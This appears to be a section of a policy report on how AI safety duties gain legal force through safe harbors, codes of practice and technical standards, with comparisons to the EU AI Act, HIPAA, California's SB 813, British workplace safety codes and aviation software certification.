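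On Parrillo's account, AI providers should feel considerable pressure to follow the guidelines. They do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, which removes one major source of pressure. But the largest providers will deal repeatedly with the AI Office, which encourages "close informal cooperation" while they are training their models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of their global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

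The provider of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can still argue that it poses no systemic risk. The European Commission will consider benchmark results and other evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It will not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to exempt the model, because the provider would still have a risk to assess and reduce. Two equally capable models can therefore receive the same classification even if their developers release them very differently.

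This comes close to a capability rule, but it determines only which providers owe the stricter duties, as the GDPR count determines who must carry out an assessment. Safeguards are left out at this stage for good reason, because a provider could otherwise escape supervision by citing protections that no official had examined. They count later, when the AI Office considers whether the provider has done enough to mitigate systemic risk under Article 55. The guidelines give no figure for how much is enough, so more specific content for that duty has to come from other sources. These include the Code, the Signatory Taskforce for companies that have signed it, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which interprets one of the Code's commitments and includes a checklist.

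## What does a safe harbor do to the duty behind it?

A firm that follows an agency's guidance can still lose in court, but a safe harbor gives the firm a legal benefit for taking the listed steps. The larger the benefit, the more likely firms are to treat the steps as the whole duty. The size of the benefit depends on how a firm would fare without the safe harbor.

### Industry custom and reasonable care

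In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. Radio stations had broadcast forecasts of bad weather, but neither tug had a working receiver. Few tug owners supplied receivers, so the company that owned these two tugs could argue that it had been as careful as its competitors.

The appeals court judge Learned Hand rejected that argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Receivers were cheap, and he found that the tugs would have taken shelter if their masters had heard the forecasts. He accepted that reasonable care is usually what careful people in a trade do. But he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must decide in the end what care requires. The case did not fully test this principle, because Hand also found that tug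 owners had no settled custom about radios. American lawyers still cite it for the rule that following custom is evidence of reasonable care but does not prove it.

A developer that tests its models as its competitors do has a fairly good defense if someone sues it for negligence, but a jury could still decide that the whole industry tests too little.

### How strong the protection can be

Suppose a developer pays an outside body to check its model, the model later contributes to an injury, and the injured person sues the developer for negligence. A statute could help the developer in any of four ways.

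| Protection | Effect in the lawsuit | Can the injured person win by proving carelessness? |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | The court must reject the claim | No |
| Affirmative defense | The developer wins if it proves that it passed the check | No, once the developer has proved this |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes that the developer took reasonable care until someone shows otherwise | Yes |
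| Evidence of reasonable care | The court weighs the check along with everything else | Yes |

Immunity and a complete affirmative defense can lead to the same result, but a developer relying on the defense has to raise it and prove the facts. A presumption that the developer took reasonable care changes little if it disappears as soon as the injured person produces contrary evidence, because in an ordinary negligence case she already has to prove that the developer was careless. Treating compliance only as evidence of reasonable care hardly creates a safe harbor, since Hand's approach already allowed a court to consider what a firm had done.

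The effect of a safe harbor also depends on what a developer must prove to qualify. A developer can easily prove that it held a certificate on a given date. If the statute instead protects developers that "substantially comply" with a long and flexible framework, the parties can argue about substantial compliance much as they would have argued about reasonable care.

### Two ways to de-identify medical records

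The US medical privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) allow an unusually clear comparison because one regulation contains both an open-ended risk test and a checklist. The rules restrict how hospitals and insurers share patient information, but they do not cover records that no longer identify anyone. An organization can use either the risk test or the checklist to show that it has de-identified its records.

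It can ask a person with suitable statistical knowledge to determine that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small", even with other information the recipient could reasonably obtain. The expert must document the methods and results. The Department of Health and Human Services, which wrote the rules, said in 2012 guidance that no single number defines "very small".

Or it can remove 18 kinds of identifier, a method the department calls "safe harbor". The list includes names, telephone numbers, medical record numbers and full-face photographs. Dates connected with a patient, such as a hospital admission date, must be removed except for the year. Most geographic detail below state level must also be removed, although the first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. Ages over 89 must be combined into a single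 "90 or older" group.

A small part of the open-ended duty remains even under the list. An organization cannot use the list if it has "actual knowledge" that someone could identify a patient from the remaining information. For example, a record might give the patient's occupation as former president of the state university. But under the department's guidance, knowing about studies of re-identification techniques does not by itself count as actual knowledge, so a hospital can rely on the list even if it knows that such lists sometimes fail.

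Once an organization has completed the list, its records fall outside the privacy rules, which is close to immunity. An expert's finding has the same legal effect, but a regulator could later question the expert's qualifications or methods. Suppose a dataset would be worth $30,000 more to a hospital with the admission dates left in, and an expert is willing to certify it. If the hospital's lawyer sees a 5% chance of a dispute costing $1 million, the expected loss is $50,000, so the hospital removes the dates. Her estimate may be far too high, but she has few past disputes to check it against. When a hospital uses the list instead of an expert, other hospitals' lawyers learn nothing more about how often experts' findings are disputed.

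The available evidence on use fits this explanation. Malin, Benitez and Masys wrote in *Never too old for anonymity* (2011) that many healthcare organizations relied on the list and rarely used the expert method, because researchers had published few procedures for it. This was the judgment of specialists, not a survey finding. Organizations do not have to report which method they use, so there is no official count. The expert method may appeal more to companies that sell health data, because their customers will pay for exact dates and places.

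### What the list leaves out

For ordinary demographic data, the list seems to keep the risk low. *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule* (Benitez and Malin, 2010) estimated that between 0.01% and 0.25% of a state's population would be unique on the characteristics the list allows, or 1,000 to 25,000 people in a state of ten million. These figures assume an attacker with a complete population register, and a real attacker would usually have less information.

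Kwok and Lafky tried an actual attack in *Harder Than You Think* (2011), comparing about 15,000 hospital records that met the list's requirements with commercial marketing data. They found 20 apparent matches, of which two were correct, so the attack succeeded for about 0.013% of the records.

Other kinds of data can make people much easier to identify. In *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data* (2017), Sweeney and colleagues used data from a study of pollution in California homes that described the houses as well as the residents. They correctly named about a quarter of the participants in one group, although the data met the list's requirements. The group was small and the communities distinctive, so the result does not apply to hospital records in general. But it shows that two datasets can pass the same checklist and carry very different risks.

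The list covers only the fields in a dataset, but the risk also depends on who receives the data. An expert could treat records sent to a university under a strict contract differently from the same records posted online, but the result under the list is the same for both. An AI model's capability score has the same limitation because it does not depend on who can use the model.

The list also doesn't allow trade-offs. Malin and colleagues showed that an organization could release ages over 89 without exceeding the risk that the list permits, if it made other details less precise. A hospital that follows the list still has to remove those ages. The regulators considered risk when they drew up the list, as the population limit for ZIP codes shows. But the list has stayed essentially the same since 2002, while far more personal data has become available for matching.

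### When a safe harbor changes little

Doctors have long sought similar protection from malpractice liability when they follow an approved clinical guideline. In *Greatest Impact of Safe Harbor Rule May Be to Improve Patient Safety, Not Reduce Liability Claims Paid by Physicians*, Kachalia and colleagues (2014) reviewed 266 past claims to estimate what such a law might have done in Oregon. They concluded that it would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favor in about 1% of the claims.

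The low figure is less surprising given that the protection matters only if a guideline covers the disputed treatment and the doctor followed it but still lost or settled. Courts also tend to judge doctors by what their peers do, more than they do tug owners, so a doctor who followed an accepted guideline already had a good defense.

A review of old claims cannot show how doctors would have behaved if the protection had existed. Some might have followed the guidelines more often and injured fewer patients, which is the benefit the study's title emphasizes, but others might have followed a guideline that did not suit the patient. Still, HIPAA's list can displace the open-ended duty more easily than clinical guidelines can, because an organization can apply the list to almost any dataset. Many malpractice disputes concern decisions that no guideline covers.

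### Texas and Colorado

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, includes a defense linked to a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. A company avoids liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized framework. Following the framework is not enough on its own, although summaries often describe the defense as protecting companies that do. A company can also qualify without a risk framework if it discovers the violation through testing, through feedback from others or by following state agencies' guidelines.

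NIST's profile describes 12 risks and suggests just over 200 actions. It is part of a wider framework that lets organizations decide how much risk to tolerate. A lawyer could turn the actions into a checklist, but a company that completed it could not be sure a court would find substantial compliance. The Texas act refers to the most recent version of the profile, so NIST can change what the defense requires without a vote in Texas.

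The defense also applies to an unusual kind of duty, because most of the act's main prohibitions for private companies depend on intent. For example, the act bans developing an AI system in order to encourage people to harm themselves. A company could carelessly create a serious risk without breaking such a prohibition, so we can learn little from Texas about how a safe harbor would affect a duty to manage risk.

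Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI is a closer comparison. As passed, it required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, for example in decisions about jobs or loans. A company that met the act's specific requirements, such as documentation and impact assessments, would get a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. A separate affirmative defense covered companies that found and corrected a violation while following NIST's framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent.

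Under this design, the legislature and the attorney general would write the requirements for the presumption, while NIST and the standards bodies would supply much of the content of the affirmative defense. Colorado's lawmakers have since revisited the act, first voting in 2025 to postpone its start to June 2026, so the 2024 text is a better guide to the design than to companies' current duties.

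### California's SB 813

California considered several kinds of protection in Senate Bill 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. The protection began as a near-complete shield against liability and ended as a clause about evidence.

| Version | Protection for a company | Who would write the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Affirmative defense for certified models, except for intentional misconduct | Private certifiers that the attorney general approved |
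| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | Rebuttable presumption of due care, for developers only | Private certifiers, with baseline requirements from the attorney general |
| June 2026 | None | A new state commission |
| Enacted | An audit is relevant evidence, but not conclusive | Partly unclear: the state sets criteria for verifiers, which propose their own methods |

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, criticized the bill's original defense as near-total immunity. It gave the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts cars using it on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer unless the misconduct was intentional. A company using a certified product would also have a reason not to look for dangers, since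 knowing about them might make its conduct appear intentional.

The analysis predicted a "check-the-box" approach, in which developers would have little financial reason to do more than certification required. It also warned that certifiers would compete for customers by lowering their requirements. Fathom, the organization that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

Business groups also opposed the bill, partly because its terms were too open. The California Chamber of Commerce asked what objective criteria could replace phrases such as "acceptable mitigation of risk". A company that has to qualify for certification wants to know exactly what will pass, though a lawyer for an injured person might prefer to keep that phrase open.

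The April amendments replaced the defense with a presumption that contrary evidence could overcome. By January 2026, the presumption was missing from the provisions listed in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), although its cost estimate still referred to one. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no defense or presumption. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a technical standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

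This is close to where *The T.J. Hooper* left the law. The Consumer Attorneys of California had argued in 2025 that the original shield was unnecessary, because a company could already cite its compliance with good technical standards as evidence of care. The enacted clause mainly saves a developer from arguing that the audit is relevant. It does not specify which side the audit should help, so a report that identified a weakness could hurt a developer that then ignored it.

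### How a voluntary audit could become expected

SB 813 expressly allows companies to develop and deploy AI without an audit, and failure to follow one of its technical standards cannot by itself create liability. But the Business Software Alliance's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter opposing the bill, warned that companies might buy audits defensively. The alliance asked for a clause preventing courts from treating the lack of an audit as independent proof of negligence. The enacted law has no such clause, so a claimant could still cite the lack of an audit as part of a wider argument.

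Advisers have begun to encourage audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a legal briefing, says that the exact meaning of the evidence clause is unclear but that an audit may give developers some protection. It also advises investors to ask further questions if a company has no audit record. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* goes further, describing the laws as requiring audits. If investors and customers come to expect an audit, companies may need one whatever its value in court.

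This pressure is still a prediction, because the state has not yet designated any of the "independent verification organizations" that the act creates. The recitals of the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describe these organizations as having the technical expertise to review AI models objectively for safety risks. According to the Mondaq briefing, the order moved the deadline for publishing the designation criteria from January 2028 to May 2027.

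### Who decides what an audit measures

The June 2026 version of SB 813 would have given the state a direct role in defining safety. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) explains, a seven-member commission would have written a minimum compliance standard and a more demanding "advanced safety standard". The advanced standard would have had to include criteria for whether a system's risk was appropriate, given its intended purpose and the severity and likelihood of potential harms. The California Chamber of Commerce feared that the commission's standards might become "de facto regulatory benchmarks" without the usual rulemaking procedures.

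Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and both standards. Under the enacted law, the state's Government Operations Agency decides who qualifies as a verifier. It must consider whether applicants can assess risk and choose suitable metrics, but they propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must also convene working groups on the "identification of standards". The Business Software Alliance pointed out that the bill does not establish who formally identifies a technical standard, or how a court should decide whether it applies to a particular system.

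The companion act, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates auditors but gives the companies they audit no defense. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that companies need to comply with state law. Auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. In their reports, they must state whether the company has followed its own safety protocols, as far as the audit covers them. An auditor could complete much of this work without estimating the probability of harm. Where the law requires a developer to publish and follow a safety framework, as California's SB 53 does, the auditor may mostly be comparing the developer's conduct with the developer's own document.

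Companies also choose and pay their auditors. SB 813 bars verifiers from accepting payment that depends on their findings, but a verifier may still hope for repeat business. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. An expert panel that Newsom convened has recommended that California consider a system in which the state assigns evaluations to auditors.

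The panel's recommendations would also make California's voluntary arrangement mandatory. Large developers would have to meet baseline requirements for safety, security and transparency. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verifiers would have to turn those requirements into testing procedures. The recommendations need legislation to take effect. That legislation would set the general duty, and verifiers would decide much of what the duty requires in practice.

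That content could concern risk or capability. OpenAI supported both California acts. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the company also urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. Newsom vetoed a broader AI bill in 2024 partly because it relied on model size without adequately accounting for whether companies deployed their systems in high-risk settings. A verifier can test capability with access to the model alone, but to assess those settings it would also need to know how customers use the model.

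## How does a voluntary code of practice gain legal force?

A safe harbor rewards a firm for taking listed steps. Lawmakers can also give a document legal force, even one they call voluntary, by making it harder for firms to depart from it. British workplace safety law has worked this way since 1974.

### Britain's approved codes

Britain used to rely on detailed safety rules for particular industries. Lord Robens, who reviewed the system in 1972, counted nine main groups of statutes with nearly 500 sets of regulations under them, and complained of "too much law". *Reclaiming health and safety for all* (Löfstedt, 2011) recounts that Parliament responded with an act that set broad goals and left the detail to codes and guidance. The act requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable".

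In 1949, Lord Justice Asquith explained "reasonably practicable" as a comparison between the risk and the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. An employer can stop adding precautions only when the burden of doing more would be in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Suppose a machine guard would prevent £1,500 of expected harm. An employer would probably have to fit it if it cost £2,000, but probably not if it cost £50,000. The test has no fixed ratio, so employers have to guess when a disproportion counts as gross.

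Approved codes of practice reduce guesswork about what a legal duty requires. Under section 16 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, can approve a code that it or anyone else has written. HSE must first consult other public bodies and get a minister's consent.

Section 17 then gives the code its legal force. Departing from a code does not by itself make anyone liable. But if an employer is on trial for breaching a duty, and the prosecution proves that the employer did not follow a relevant part of the code, the court must treat the matter as proved unless the employer shows that it complied in some other way. According to HSE's *Proving the offence*, a guide to the rules of evidence for health and safety prosecutions, the employer must show that this is more likely than not (the "balance of probabilities").

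Suppose a regulation requires "suitable" training for forklift drivers, and an approved code recommends a refresher course every three years. Without the code, the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the training was unsuitable. The code means it only has to prove that a driver went more than three years without a refresher. The employer can still win, but it now has to persuade the court that its training was suitable, perhaps by showing that it tested its drivers every year.

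The shift matters less for duties that include the words "reasonably practicable", because section 40 of the act already requires the employer to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. In those cases, the code mainly gives the court a specific precaution to compare with what the employer did. Ordinary guidance can serve a similar purpose, since HSE suggests that prosecutors use HSE or industry guidance as evidence.

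Section 17 does not give matching protection to an employer that follows the code. In practice, though, a prosecutor would struggle to argue that measures the regulator had approved were inadequate.

### What Löfstedt found

Given section 17, we might expect employers to treat approved codes as mandatory. Löfstedt's government-commissioned review contains mostly indirect evidence of this. He received over 250 written responses and held more than 30 meetings. People with complaints were probably more likely to respond, so we can't use the review to estimate how common each problem was.

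Most of the people he heard from valued the 53 approved codes then in force, though some found them too long or technical. Some also said that HSE's documents made it hard to tell regulations, approved codes and ordinary guidance apart. An employer who can't tell which parts are binding has a good reason to follow all of them. A 1994 review had already found that people did not generally appreciate the codes' "limited role".

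Löfstedt's clearest examples of over-compliance involve documents with less legal force than an approved code. Many businesses paid for annual electrical tests of kettles and microwaves, although no regulation required them. Some respondents attributed the misunderstanding to guidance. Court procedures for injury claims included a sample list of documents the two sides might exchange. Some claims handlers treated the list as definitive, and insurers reportedly refused to contest a claim if any of the paperwork was missing. Consultants then advised small organizations to keep many records in case someone sued.

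These examples suggest that a document's formal status matters less than how the people who handle disputes use it. HSE brought 1,090 prosecutions in 2008/09, while injured workers and others made over 78,000 claims against employers in 2009/10. Section 17 shifts the burden of proof only in prosecutions, so it cannot explain why employers worried about civil claims. In a report on its reforms, the UK Government also blamed fear of lawsuits and excessive advice from unqualified consultants.

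Employers can want specific rules even after a regulator has removed them for good reasons. Until 2005, construction firms had to use particular equipment for work at a height of two metres or more. Officials dropped the threshold so that employers would assess the risk of a fall from any height. In 2010/11, falls from below two metres caused 2,949 major injuries to workers, compared with 475 from greater heights, so the old threshold had left out many serious falls. But few managers could correctly define "work at height", and some people wondered whether the regulations covered standing on a small stool. Löfstedt recommended reviewing the regulations and their guidance, and wanted HSE to keep explaining what was reasonably practicable for specific activities.

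### Technical standards in EU product law

The EU has used a more formal version of this arrangement since 1985. The case note *The harmonized standards before the ECJ* describes how legislation sets only the "essential requirements" for a product, such as safety, and leaves the technical detail to private bodies of experts and business representatives.

The European Commission asks a body such as the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) to write a technical standard for a type of product. When the standard is finished, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it "harmonized". A manufacturer that follows the standard then gets a presumption of conformity with the essential requirements it covers. Under the construction products law then in force, the manufacturer could sell the product throughout the EU, and national governments could not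 add requirements of their own.

Manufacturers can still prove compliance in other ways, but they then have to convince officials that their method satisfies the legislation. A company that follows the technical standard only has to show that it did so. Most companies therefore have a strong reason to follow the standard, even though it is officially optional.

### *James Elliott* and the status of technical standards

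In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether a harmonized technical standard is law. James Elliott had built a youth center in Dublin on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked, making the building unusable, and repairs cost €1.5 million. An Irish court found that the rock contained pyrite, a mineral made of iron and sulfur, and did not meet the Irish version of the standard, particularly on sulfur content. On appeal, Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU court whether it could interpret the standard, since a private body had written it.

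The Court of Justice held that it could, because the document "forms part of EU law". Authorities have to consult it to decide whether a product gets the presumption of conformity, so it has legal effects even though manufacturers can prove compliance in other ways. The Court also stressed the Commission's role in requesting the document, supervising its drafting and publishing its reference.

But the technical standard did not settle the dispute between the two companies. It required a particular test for sulfur, and the Irish court asked whether only that test could prove a breach of contract. The Court of Justice held that the Irish court could accept other evidence, including later tests. The presumption also did not decide whether the rock was of good enough quality under Irish sales law. EU product law governed access to the market, and a buyer could still sue over a product that authorities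 had to allow on sale.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling goes. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, sees it as opening the way for European courts to become more closely involved in technical standards. *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* gives a narrower reading, in which "part of Union law" concerns only the Court's power to answer questions from national courts. That reading became harder to defend in March 2024, when the Court again treated technical standards as part of EU law. The case was about public access to standards, mostly for toys, and the Court annulled the Commission's refusal of access because it found an overriding public interest in disclosure.

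### Where the Code fits

The AI Act uses the same structure, with the Code as a temporary substitute for a harmonized technical standard. Until such a standard is published, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with the duties of all providers of general-purpose models, such as documentation (Article 53(4)), and with the extra duties for models with systemic risk (Article 55(2)). Only the standard gives a presumption of conformity. A provider that uses neither must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses.

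| Document | A firm that follows it | A firm that departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| UK approved code | Gets no express protection under section 17 | Must prove in a criminal trial that it complied another way |
| The EU Code | May use it to demonstrate compliance | Must show the Commission an adequate alternative |
| EU harmonized technical standard | Gets a presumption of conformity | Must demonstrate compliance another way |

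The Code is most like the British codes in how it treats firms that depart from it. But section 17 specifies what a criminal court must conclude if the employer offers no good alternative. Article 55(2) requires the provider to explain itself, but doesn't settle who would have to prove what if the provider challenged a Commission fine in court.

Article 56 governs how codes are drawn up. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers. The providers had a reason to cooperate because the Commission could have imposed common rules if no adequate code had been ready by August 2025.

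In its 2024 form, Article 56 also allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by adopting an implementing act, a binding measure that puts legislation into effect. The Commission took the smaller step of publishing an opinion on 1 August 2025. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025) reports that the opinion found the Code met the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. The AI Board, which represents the member states, also found the Code adequate, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025).

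The endorsement lets providers rely on the Code when dealing with the AI Office. Before the decision, the law firm Jones Day told clients in *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that signatories could do this once the EU had endorsed the Code. But Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" that a signatory has met its legal duties. California's lawmakers later used similar wording for the audits in SB 813.

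### What signing changes

The Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Under its July 2025 guidelines, the AI Office will focus on whether signatories are keeping to the Code, and the Commission may consider their commitments when deciding the size of a fine.

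A provider that does not sign has to tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain why they satisfy the Act. The guidelines suggest a "gap analysis", in which the provider compares its measures with those in the Code. The provider can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works.

The gap analysis extends the Code's influence to companies that rejected it. A non-signatory's lawyers would have to go through the Code measure by measure and justify each difference, much as an employer does after departing from a British approved code. Adopting some of the measures may be easier than explaining why they are unnecessary. But the guidelines do not require a gap analysis, and a provider with strong evidence for its own approach could present that evidence instead.

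The Code also leaves signatories some room to use different methods. Samwald and colleagues wrote that a method with equal or better safety results and greater efficiency should count as an advance in the state of the art. A signatory could use that passage to defend a new method, though it would first need to show that the safety results were at least as good.

### Who signed

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI objected to parts of the Code, especially on copyright, and signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

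Most of the leading American developers accepted the Safety and Security chapter, including one that rejected the rest of the Code. Their acceptance matters more for safety than the total number of signatories, because many signatories were small firms with no model near the systemic-risk threshold, and the chapter did not apply to them. Major Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign.

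Meta's refusal shows that a large company can judge that the drawbacks of signing outweigh the benefits. The Code can still influence Meta, because the AI Office can use it as a comparison when assessing Meta's alternative way of complying.

### The missing technical standard

The Code was supposed to serve until a harmonized technical standard for general-purpose models arrived. None existed when the Code came out, and none appears to have replaced it since. The Commission's first request for technical standards on AI, in 2023, concerned high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Samwald and colleagues allow for signatories relying on international technical standards that cover the same ground, but this would not give the signatories a presumption of conformity.

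A replacement could take years. In the *James Elliott* case, the Commission requested the technical standard for crushed rock in July 1998, CEN approved it in September 2002, and its reference appeared in the Official Journal in March 2003. At that pace, a request made in October 2026 would produce a usable document in mid-2031.

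## What happened when other fields regulated by probability?

Whoever writes a technical standard for AI risk will have to decide whether to include a probability. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors, toxic air pollution and banks faced a similar choice. In each field, they tried to judge firms by an estimate of risk and later added more specific requirements to supplement it.

### One in a billion flight hours

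US regulations require catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable". A catastrophic failure is one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. The regulations define "extremely improbable" in words, as not expected during the service life of all aircraft of one type. The number comes from FAA guidance, the advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which puts it at about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight hour. A "hazardous" failure, which might kill a few passengers, is allowed to be a hundred times as likely.

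*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains where the figure of one in a billion per hour could have come from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failures, an aircraft can be lost in 100 ways. For the fleet to have no more than about one expected loss over its life, each failure can have a probability of at most about one in a billion per hour (1 ÷ (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹).

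Some aircraft types now number in the thousands. A fleet of 1,000 would fly ten times as many hours as a fleet of 100, and the same reasoning would give a limit of one in ten billion. The FAA has kept the figure of one in a billion, which dates from the Concorde program, because aircraft designed to it have proved acceptably safe in service.

Engineers can often support such a number for hardware, because manufacturers know how often parts fail. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic pumps and needs only one, and each fails about once in 30,000 hours. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is roughly one in a billion. But one fire might destroy both pumps, so the FAA expects designers to look for common causes. With very few exceptions, the regulations also forbid designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic. The FAA does not accept a calculated probability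 of one in a billion as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### Why aircraft software got a list of objectives

Software does not wear out as a pump does. It fails whenever circumstances expose a programming error, and engineers have no table of how often that will happen. They could run the software and count the failures, but Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* shows that this would take too long. If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running ten copies around the clock would wait about 114,000 years on average for one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait about 114 years.

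Correcting errors during testing does not save enough time. Butler and Finelli of NASA reanalyzed an experiment in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first correction and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 errors to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA therefore accepts evidence about how a company developed them. The main document for software is DO-178, a set of industry guidelines first issued in 1982. A company works out the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft, and the severity of that effect determines the software's level. The level determines how many objectives the company must meet, such as tracing each requirement through to the code. DO-178 is formally optional, but a company that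 uses it should meet every objective for its level, according to *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation regulator.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Guideline probability per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B (1992) | Objectives in DO-178C (current) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 | 71 |
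| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 65 | 69 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 | 62 |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 28 | 26 |
| E | None | No limit | 0 | 0 |

Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools, publishes a similar table. The objectives in it concern whether the software correctly implements its requirements, and none of them measures how often the software fails. Completing 71 objectives therefore doesn't show a failure rate of one in a billion, though a reader could easily conclude from the table that it does. Moving from level B to level A adds two objectives and more independent checking, while the tolerable failure rate falls by a factor of 100, which Rushby calls a "conundrum".

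In *Explaining Software Certification*, Rushby sets out a proposed solution, in which the extra work raises confidence that the software has no dangerous errors at all. If level A leaves a 1% chance that such an error exists, there is at least a 99% chance that the whole fleet will never suffer a catastrophic software failure. The other 1% matters less at first, because ten aircraft flying for six months accumulate only about 10,000 hours, and flight tests can give reasonable confidence for that long. Each period without a failure then adds confidence about the next. The argument is plausible, but the 1% is an assumption, and Rushby says that researchers still need good estimates of it.

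Even a long safe record is limited evidence of future safety. When Rushby made his calculation, the Airbus A320 family had flown about 100 million hours without a catastrophic software failure. From that record alone, he estimated about a 50% chance that it would fly another 100 million hours without one.

Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. He credited DO-178, along with careful accident investigation, experienced companies and slow changes in aircraft design. But he also warned that most errors in aircraft software come from faulty requirements, which correct code will still carry out. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acting on readings from a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of this software as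 less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly. A company can complete every objective for a software level after misjudging the severity that determined the level.

The FAA still considers it infeasible to estimate the probability of crew errors. It lets companies assume that pilots will act correctly if they can recognize the problem and their workload is not excessive. Its 2024 circular puts more emphasis on documenting pilots' response times, as Congress instructed after the crashes.

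DO-178 also shows how hard it can be to depart from a list of objectives when nobody wrote down the reasons for them. A company may propose another method if it satisfies the "intent" of an objective. One level A objective requires tests derived from the requirements to exercise the code's decisions in a particular way. Its obvious purpose is thorough testing, but it also forces companies to write detailed requirements and exposes code that no requirement calls for. Rushby points out that a replacement could serve the first purpose and miss the other two.

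Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can sometimes estimate software reliability usefully. He worked at a British defense laboratory, where the duty was to make risk as low as reasonably practicable. Estimation will not work for every system, so technical standards are unlikely to require it. A company that only follows the standard may therefore miss a chance to reduce risk.

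### Nuclear power and the damaged core

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public and left the regulator to decide what that meant. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, officials told Congress in 1956 that they wanted to reduce the probability of accidents to "an acceptable minimum". They had no way to calculate that probability, so they assumed that certain accidents would happen and required reactors to withstand them, with several layers of protection in case one layer failed.

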